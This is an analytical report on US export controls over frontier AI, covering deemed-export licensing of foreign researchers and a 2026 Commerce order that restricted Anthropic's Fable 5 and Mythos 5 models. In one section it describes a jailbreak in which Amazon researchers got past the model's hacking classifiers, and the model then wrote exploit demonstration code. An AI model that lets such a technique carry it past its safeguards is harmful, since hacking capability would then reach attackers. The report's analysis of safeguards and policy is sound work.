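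Section 744.6 would have been a poor substitute. It requires a cloud company to get a license when it knows it is helping a listed program, whereas the proposal was meant to reveal who the customers were. The proposal also concerned cyberattacks, which are not on ECRA's list. The choice of statute is only weak evidence that officials saw these gaps, because an emergency over foreign hacking had been in place since 2015 and was convenient to use.

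Writing for a Georgetown University research center, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported customer identification in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They advised BIS to hold off on monitoring AI training until allies agreed to adopt similar rules, presumably because customers could otherwise take their business abroad. The proposed rule seems to have stalled, since FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an automated index of federal rules, lists no final version.

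Even if BIS had adopted it, an American developer that rented chips to train its own model would have had nothing to report. The cloud company would not have had to report the run either, because its customer was American.

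## Licenses for foreign researchers at American AI companies

Export law still affects a developer that trains its own model on American chips, because some of its researchers are foreign citizens on work visas. Showing them controlled technology or source code is a deemed export. If the Commerce Department required licenses for those disclosures, part of a training team might have to stop work immediately. The government came close to this when its June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign staff for about two weeks.

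### Whose nationality counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, say that the EAR "does not regulate employment matters". A company may employ anyone who has permission to work in the United States, but it may need an export license before that person sees certain information.

Green card holders are exempt. For a researcher on a visa, BIS goes by the latest citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain as British for as long as that residency lasts, even while the researcher is working in California. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS can examine their family, professional and financial ties to decide which country they are closest to.

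A researcher's other employer can also create a license requirement. If a visiting scholar is on leave from an organization on the Entity List, BIS treats a disclosure to the scholar as a disclosure to that organization, so the host may need a license even for technology it could freely show to other people from the same country. This does not apply to scholars who have left the organization.

### What an AI company would have to license

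An employer needs a license to share technology or source code with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same material to the employee's country. At the end of 2026, an AI developer probably doesn't need a license for most of what it has. The entry for model weights was removed from the Commerce Control List in November, and ordinary training code probably never had one.

The exemptions for published work and fundamental research also allow a good deal of work without a license. Any employee may study published papers and open models, and research that a company intends to publish can qualify even if every journal rejects it. But the same researcher could easily work on a secret training method, which is not exempt, on the same day.

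Object code is also exempt, so a foreign engineer can run a compiled program without receiving a deemed export. This is of limited help to an AI company because engineers write much of their training code in Python, which they normally read, edit and run as source code.

Controlled technology is more common in chip design, and several AI companies now design their own chips. When BIS restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it excluded deemed exports from the new license requirement, so the new rule did not require American companies to get licenses for their Chinese engineers. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, reports that officials thought the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of unlawful transfers.

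BIS asked for public comments on the exclusion in October 2023. Most commenters supported it, warning that licensing would interfere with recruiting, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt planning. BIS kept the exclusion, which was still in force in September 2024. It applied only to that one license requirement, so technology that BIS controls for other reasons could still need a license.

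This episode is good evidence of how the government valued foreign engineers at the time, but weaker evidence that the warnings were accurate, since employers had an interest in making them. Such an exclusion also matters to more people now. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 chip rule added five countries, including Brazil, and covers technology as well as chips going to them. Without an exclusion, a company could need a license for a Brazilian chip engineer in California.

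### Applications and internal walls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. A company with 300 foreign researchers would therefore have to file 300 applications.

Each license application needs copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization, and a résumé that explains every gap in employment or education. BIS also asks for the person's research history and any military service. In a separate letter, the company must say where the disclosure will happen, which technology it involves and what the person will do with it. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description. This is a difficulty for a laboratory that does not know what its researchers will be working on in six months.

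The last document is a *technology control plan*, which sets out how the company will keep the technology from people who have no license to see it. BIS looks for six elements:

- a commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- screening of personnel
- training
- self-evaluation

At an AI company, such a plan would probably mean separate code repositories, restricted access to stored weights, and meetings closed to some employees. It would also have to cover conversation, since an engineer can release technology by describing it over lunch. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a release must actually reveal the technology. A foreign employee who could open a restricted folder but never does has therefore not received a deemed export.

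BIS's stated policy is to approve a license application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the license conditions. The company must report once a year on the researcher's immigration and job status. The license lasts only as long as the researcher's visa and work authorization, and if the researcher gets a green card, the company no longer needs a license.

BIS has done little to check how well companies' internal controls work. *Management Alert* (Scott 2023) found that the bureau relied partly on these controls over chip technology but did not test them. In 2002, Congress's auditors recommended a program to monitor compliance with deemed export licenses, but nine years later there still wasn't one. A company under an emergency order would largely have to police itself, so a cautious one might keep foreign staff away from more than the order required.

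### How long BIS takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combines deemed exports with every other kind of license in its annual totals. It also has separate statistics on deemed exports for 2018 to 2022, before it had put any model weights on its control list. The table includes both the recent totals and the older figures on deemed exports.

| Period | What the figure covers | Result | Source |
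|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | Deemed export licenses for Chinese citizens | About 310 approved, 40 percent of all approvals for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Fiscal 2004–2009 | Deemed export licenses for people from 13 countries of concern | About 3,200 people | GAO's *Export Controls* |
| Fiscal 2022 | All applications involving China | 69.9 percent approved, 77 days on average | Shepardson, for Reuters |
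| Fiscal 2023 | All 37,943 applications | 85 percent approved, 13 percent returned without action, 2 percent denied, 38 days | Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 applications of all kinds | 62 days | Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* |

Over six years, about 3,200 people from the 13 countries received deemed export licenses, while the United States issued 1.05 million specialty work visas in high-technology fields to citizens of the same countries, or about three people licensed for every 1,000 visas. Most of the visa holders' jobs probably did not require a license, but GAO warned that some employers might not know about the requirement.

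BIS is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps. BIS has nine days for a first review and can then send the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to an interagency committee and sometimes to a second, more senior one. The clock can stop in a few situations, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

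Average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, by BIS's count, and 62 in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came before the Commerce Department lost about a fifth of its staff. Critics of the current administration compare 2025 with 2023, and a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) links the delays to the staff losses and cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely.

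Some applications also take much longer than the average. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a trade group that wants faster licensing. Two-thirds had licenses of some kind pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. Delays in deemed export licenses affected 35 percent, and some companies said they had trouble staffing research projects as a result.

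One AI company's 300 applications would equal less than four days of BIS's usual intake. Ten such companies would add a tenth to the year's total, and their applications would arrive together and raise unfamiliar technical questions. BIS has not prepared well for surges. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

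### Counting the researchers who would need licenses

There appears to be no public count of how many researchers at the leading American AI companies are foreign persons under export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls foreign talent "key to AI's development" but gives no number. Published figures on immigrants in AI usually measure something else:

| What a figure counts | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
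|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Naturalized Americans and green card holders | Almost nobody |
| Country of first degree | Naturalized Americans, green card holders, and Americans who studied abroad | Foreigners who took their first degree in the United States |
| Applications for one type of work visa | People who never took the job or now hold a green card | People on other visas |
| Citizenship | Green card holders | Almost nobody |

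A company can have many more foreign-born employees than foreign persons under export law. Suppose 550 of a company's 1,000 technical staff were born abroad. If 150 of them have become American citizens and another 100 hold green cards, only 300 are foreign persons. A newspaper could accurately report that most of the technical staff are immigrants, but an export order covering every foreign person would affect fewer than a third of the staff, and an order limited to Chinese citizens would affect even fewer.

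### A company with 1,000 technical staff

Suppose this company receives a letter requiring a license before any foreign person sees its training code or weights. The company has 700 exempt staff and 300 who need licenses, and it files the applications in two weeks. Anyone whose application is not approved the first time stays off the work for the rest of the year.

| | At the 2025 speed and 2023 approval rate | At the 2022 speed and approval rate for China | No answers for a year |
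|---|---|---|---|
| Days until staff return, including filing | 76 | 91 | More than 365 |
| Staff who return | 255 | 210 | 0 |
| Share of the year's staff time lost | 10 percent | 14 percent | 30 percent |

The figures in the first column are probably optimistic because they come mostly from ordinary exports. If officials had just declared a model dangerous, they might adopt a presumption of denial, which would make the usual approval rate irrelevant and put the company closer to the last column.

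The effect on each job depends on what the person has to see:

| Job | What it requires | While the application is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the main training run | Training code and weights | Stops |
| Repairing the run when it fails | Training code and internal records | Mostly stops |
| Writing software that makes the chips faster | Source code | Stops if the letter covers that code |
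| Testing the model through its ordinary interface | Prompts and replies | Depends on whether access is a release, which lawyers dispute |
| Collecting and cleaning data | Data and some source code | Partly continues |
| Research meant for publication | Published papers and open models | Continues |

A run already under way would probably continue. The chips do not need a license, and the 700 exempt employees can keep reading the code and restarting machines. The greatest danger is that none of the remaining staff would understand some essential part of the system. Suppose the run depends on 40 such parts, two people understand each one, and the company's foreign staff are spread evenly. The chance that both people need licenses is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so the company should expect to lose both experts on three or four parts. If three people understand each part, it should expect to lose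 all three on about one part. Real teams often form around a few friends or former classmates, which would make the losses more uneven.

The company could still ask those experts for help. A deemed export is a disclosure *to* a foreign person, so a Chinese engineer may tell an American colleague everything they remember about the code. The American has to reply carefully, because describing a new fault in detail could be a release. Repairing a training run this way would be slow and irritating, but the company would keep access to much of the knowledge it needs most.

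The order would disrupt preparations for the next run more. Researchers test many ideas on small models before a company commits its whole cluster to one design, so with fewer researchers the company would run fewer experiments or start the run later. At a small developer, the order could stop training altogether if everyone who knew how to run it held a visa.

### Whether a company could work around the loss

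Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problems that worry the government. In the long term, he expects it to make foreign talent very difficult to recruit. The damage to recruitment could outlast the control, because a researcher who has lost access to their own project may prefer a job in London or Toronto, and others considering an American offer will hear about it.

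A large company could respond by moving exempt employees from products to training, although someone who builds billing systems could not take over a training run in a week. It could also hire Americans and green card holders from rivals. That would be harder if the order covered the whole industry rather than one company, because the companies would be competing for the same people.

Helping staff get green cards would permanently solve the licensing problem for those who succeeded, but seldom within the length of a training run. Immigration law limits how many green cards can go each year to people born in any one country, so applicants born in India and China often wait for years. The two systems treat nationality differently, so a researcher born in India who later became a British citizen is British for the export license but usually Indian for the green card queue.

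Moving work abroad, for example to an office in London, would help the company only if the order did not cover Britain, and then mainly with British staff. Sending training code to the London office is an export to Britain, and letting a Chinese citizen there see the code can be a *deemed reexport* to China. Under an order covering every foreign person everywhere, like the one in June 2026, a foreign researcher would be no better off in London.

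On balance, the evidence suggests that an order requiring licenses for foreign researchers would seriously delay a large company but not halt it. The harms that commenters described when BIS reviewed its 2022 exclusion can make a company fall behind without stopping it. The outcome would be worse if a much larger share of the staff needed licenses or if the order lasted for years.

### Research done by models

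AI models now do some of the work that a company would lose without its foreign researchers. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The EAR's definition of a foreign person covers people and organizations but not software, so an American company needs no deemed export license to let its own model read the training code.

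Suppose models lead 26 percent of the work at the company with 1,000 technical staff, and each person contributes equally to the rest. Losing 30 percent of the people would then remove about 22 percent of the total work, provided the remaining staff could supervise all the models' work. If they could also give the models more work, the loss would be smaller.

Supervision may be the harder part to replace. As models take over routine coding and experiments, the company depends more on the people who choose the experiments and can tell when a result is wrong. If many of those people hold visas, losing them could waste much of the models' work as well. They could not easily supervise without access to controlled technology, because reviewing the models' code would mean reading controlled source code.

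The estimate also comes from one company's models rating that company's own research, and leading a project doesn't mean being able to finish it without help. But the share rose quickly in six months. If it keeps rising, a license requirement for foreign staff will do less to slow a training run already under way, while a control that also cuts employees off from the models will do more.

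## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before its foreign employees could use its two newest models. The order was aimed mainly at the public, but it also affected employees because of how export law defines foreigners. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

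### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters, officials had also approved the release.

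Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

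On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to respond and had received no earlier warning that officials saw a national security threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

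According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown happened because the order took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find flaws in their own software. That weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

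### What Lutnick required

Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and it applied to no other company. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main sentence from a copy that Bloomberg saw. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models". The requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person", wherever located, and expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports. Lutnick also explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

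Some public descriptions of the order were less precise than the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on access by "any foreign national". That phrase includes green card holders, but the letter's term "foreign person" does not, so under the letter an Anthropic researcher with a green card could have kept using both models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists "domestic transfer" among the acts that needed a license. The letter said "transfer (in-country)", which covers only transfers abroad. The quoted sentence did not restrict giving either model to an American in the United States.

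The order also did not require Anthropic to take the models offline, delete their weights or stop training. None of the published quotations from the letter mentions training, though the full text, which was not yet public on June 16, could conceivably contain more. Bullock (2026), who had read the letter, described it in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* as mostly "a bunch of legalese".

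Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The two reports can both be right if he named the legal category of risk without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson also said the White House had not brought up Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with Anthropic.

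### The dispute over the jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On June 12 Anthropic said the jailbreak at issue was little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company said the model had found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

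By June 30 Anthropic had gone through Amazon's report with the government, and it reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. Anthropic tried the same task on at least eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the government's side in a statement that the newsletter thezvi reproduces. He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would have hacking abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown such a failure, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

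Anthropic compared the jailbreak with what people could already do using other models and found that it added nothing, but the administration saw a failure of the safeguards to block what they were supposed to, within three days of the launch. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. On this account, Amazon's technique got past the block on some of those requests but did not unlock anything dangerous.

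Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence on how much danger the jailbreak added, and the results favor the company. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not what a skilled attacker might have achieved by developing the same technique further.

Officials were also unclear about what would get the control lifted. Sacks wrote that the administration would lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do very little to meet the second condition. According to other press reports, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

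### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American business. Two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day showed why this had been right. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

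Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. He said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and had issued the order reluctantly.

Some evidence suggests a security motive that predated the jailbreak. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab promptly cut off that company's access when the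 government asked. This would explain why officials distrusted Anthropic's judgment about who should get its models, but it has little to do with Fable 5's safeguards.

Later that month, the government also got OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which counts against the idea that it cared only about Anthropic. But it did not send OpenAI a letter like Lutnick's. A security concern and a grudge could both have contributed, and the public evidence does not show how much each did. Anthropic still treated political retaliation as a business risk in October, when it warned in its filing for a stock market listing that its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

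### Twelve questions from the House

On June 18 two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), began with the legal basis. The members understood that Lutnick had used the rule on military intelligence users together with ECRA's provisions on emerging technologies. They asked whether Commerce had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that those provisions require and, if not, why it thought it could skip them.

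They also wanted the factual basis for finding a military intelligence risk, the technical evaluations, and the names of the agencies and outside experts involved. They asked whether other models had the same capability, including open models anyone could download, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard.

Several questions were about the disputed events of June 12: when the government first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether it asked the company to pause or fix the model voluntarily, how long it waited before issuing the order, and whether it shared the facts and gave Anthropic a chance to respond. The rest were about who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether other developers had received similar letters or soon would.

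None of the twelve members asked about Anthropic's foreign employees or about training. They were worried about the distribution and use of finished models, including by Americans.

### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, later met with Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei stayed out of the negotiations, which reduced friction, according to people close to the talks cited by The Next Web (2026).

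On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports more than 100 approved institutions, all American.

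The annex also solved the problem that had caused the shutdown. It exempted the foreign employees of each listed organization, so Anthropic only had to know where a user worked, not their nationality. That approach suits a few hundred institutions but would not have worked for Fable 5, which had been released to the general public.

Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, which Lutnick said would "remain in effect until further notice" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On June 30 he withdrew the remaining restrictions.

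| Who would receive the model | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed organizations and their foreign employees | License required for both models | License required for Fable 5 only | No license required |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | License required for both models | License required for Fable 5 only | No license required |
| All other foreign persons and all other destinations abroad | License required for both models | License required for both models | No license required |
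| Americans in the United States | No license required | No license required | No license required |

Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick's final letter attached three commitments to the withdrawal of the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

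Users got a slightly more restrictive model. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, technical staff to help test them, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. That allocation could take some computing power away from Anthropic's own training, but the company did not say how much.

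### Kessler's testimony

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread.

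When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He did not describe what CAISI had found before June 12. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not CAISI's own report. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the order, though they might still have considered the underlying model too dangerous for those safeguards to be enough.

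Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. His reply answered only part of what the four House members had asked in June, because their question concerned the separate process for identifying emerging technologies.

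Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. The June order supports his complaint, because Commerce used letters to impose, narrow and withdraw a worldwide restriction in 18 days.

### What happened inside the company

Between June 12 and June 26, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license for both models. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published anything that settles whether training, safety research or work on successor models slowed during that period. No published document ordered Anthropic to stop training anything. Customers lost access within five hours because Anthropic chose to comply by shutting everyone out. It had little practical alternative, though it could lawfully have kept serving anyone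 it knew to be an American.

On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the pause in AI development that safety experts had long wanted "may finally have happened". He reasoned that if the order became a policy for every company, frontier development would become unprofitable and might even be illegal, because so many foreigners work on it. Commerce never extended the order to every company, and even if it had, exempt staff could have continued the work.

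The order was also narrower than a letter covering a company's training code would have been, because it named two finished models. A foreign researcher at Anthropic could no longer study Mythos 5 and Fable 5 or use them as tools, but could apparently still read the training code, run experiments for the next model and use Opus 4.8.

Losing the tools may have been an important effect of the order. Ball called the order plausibly, and accidentally, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. If Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at writing and debugging research code, every foreign employee who had relied on it would have worked more slowly for two weeks. The total loss would depend on how many such employees there were and how much better the new model was at their work. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, although employees had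 probably used it before the release.

Safety research was more exposed to the order than training was, because someone studying how Mythos 5 behaves, or trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, can't switch to another model. The order could also have hindered work on a successor if Anthropic was building it from Mythos 5's weights, since a foreign employee would have needed a license to handle them. It is unclear from the published parts of the letter how much further training would turn a covered model into a different one.

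Anthropic continued some safety work while the order was in force. It trained the new classifier and tested it well enough to report how often it blocked Amazon's technique. American employees could do this without a license. But a classifier is a small system, so training one is little evidence of whether a frontier run was under way or how well it was going.

The order clearly diverted staff from other work. Technical staff met with officials almost every day, and safeguards researchers worked on a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Brown's involvement suggests that the order may also have taken attention from training, because a chief compute officer would normally work on securing computing power for it. None of this is evidence that a training run started late or stopped.

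Anthropic's prospectus offers weak evidence that the June order did not halt training for long. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus described the June restrictions and the shutdown, and warned that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm", including among employees. The article mentions no interruption to training. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious risks to its business, so a long halt would probably have made the news, though a two-week slowdown might not have been worth mentioning.

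The jump in Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research work between February and August also suggests that the order did no lasting damage to the company's use of AI in research. But two figures six months apart can't show whether that use dipped in June. Records of how many experiments the company ran that month, and how heavily it used its training clusters, would be much better evidence. Training might even have increased, since shutting down two popular models freed the chips that served them, although customers who moved to Opus 4.8 would have needed some of those chips.

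## The dispute over whether using a model is an export

Anthropic complied with the June order without challenging it in court, so no judge has decided whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it. Lawyers who studied the letter had two main doubts. The powers Commerce cited do not obviously support a rule covering every foreigner in the world. They also apply only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, and a customer can use a model without receiving any part of it. If a programmer in Toronto types a question into a model in a Texas data center and gets an answer, it is unclear whether anyone has exported anything. Whether such use counts as an export determines whether an order like this one falls mainly on a developer's customers or on the people who build its models.

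### Interim controls on emerging technology

One of the two powers is section 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first use of that provision against an AI model on the market. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the Secretary of Commerce must control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". An is-informed letter does almost exactly this. The provision is not limited to particular countries.

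The word "identified" poses a difficulty for Commerce because subsection (a) calls for identifying technologies through a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Participants must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after ECRA became law, already described the power as requiring an interagency process.

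Kessler told the House that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That may be true of most letters, but section 4817 has its own interagency requirement. The government could also reply that a control is interim because it comes before the full process has finished, and that a power to act quickly would be of little use if officials had to take public comments first. But the statute's sentence on interim controls treats them as one way to control technology that has already been identified. Its wording better supports reading them as filling the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a rule about it.

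Section 4817 supports the order's worldwide scope better than it supports the procedure. The Secretary must at least require licenses for countries under an American embargo and may go further. But in setting the level of control, the Secretary must consider which countries already face restrictions and the technology's likely users and uses. An order that treats Canada exactly like China is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

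The section also forbids the Secretary to use this power on technology described in section 1702(b) of the emergency powers law IEEPA, which protects "informational materials", such as publications and films, from emergency trade restrictions. The Harvard Law Review essay says the EAR lack this limit. That is true of the regulations in general, but section 4817 applies the limit to its own controls. A court would have to decide whether an AI model, or anything it produces, is informational material. A model's written answer looks more like a publication than a file of weights does.

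### The military-intelligence rule

The other power comes from section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" of an item because of an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence. The risk must involve one of ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau does not need interagency review or public comment to do this.

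Commerce can defend the worldwide rule by arguing that people can easily hide their identities online. The regulation covers Russian military intelligence officers "wherever located", and such an officer could open an account in Toronto as easily as in Moscow. If Anthropic cannot tell that officer from a legitimate user, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but considers it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person on that basis, regardless of country or end use.

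The rule's wording favors Mayer Brown's objection. A requirement covering every recipient on earth specifies the item but hardly the export. Other parts of the rule also make sense only for suspicious transactions. An applicant must state everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). If Commerce had followed the rule's review policy, Anthropic's application to serve a close ally's safety testers would have faced a presumption of denial.

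Commerce probably cited both powers because each is strong where the other is weak. Section 744.22 allows an immediate letter but concerns only ten countries, while section 4817 has no list of countries but requires a process that Commerce seems to have skipped. Citing both fixes neither weakness, so to cover the programmer in Toronto, Commerce would still need either a technology that agencies had properly identified or a convincing account of how the answers would reach a foreign spy agency.

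Neither power changes the definition of an export. According to HEAL Security, the letter relied on the regulations' ordinary definitions, so Commerce has to show that access to a model meets one of them.

### Weights as technology

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. He considers the weights "the cleanest fit" for export law. Anyone with enough chips can use the weights to run a private copy, so a company that sends the file abroad has transmitted the model itself. A foreign employee in California who opens the file has probably received a release of technology.

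Even here, Commerce still has to identify the item that the technology is for. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item (the EAR use the word "required"), and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before people used it to refer to chatbots. BIS avoided the problem in 2025 by giving model weights their own entry on the control list, but it has since repealed that entry.

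A company could also argue that weights are a kind of object code, because machines execute them and people cannot read them. Its foreign employees in the United States would then need no license to handle them. The argument is reasonable, but BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, and a court might well defer to that classification.

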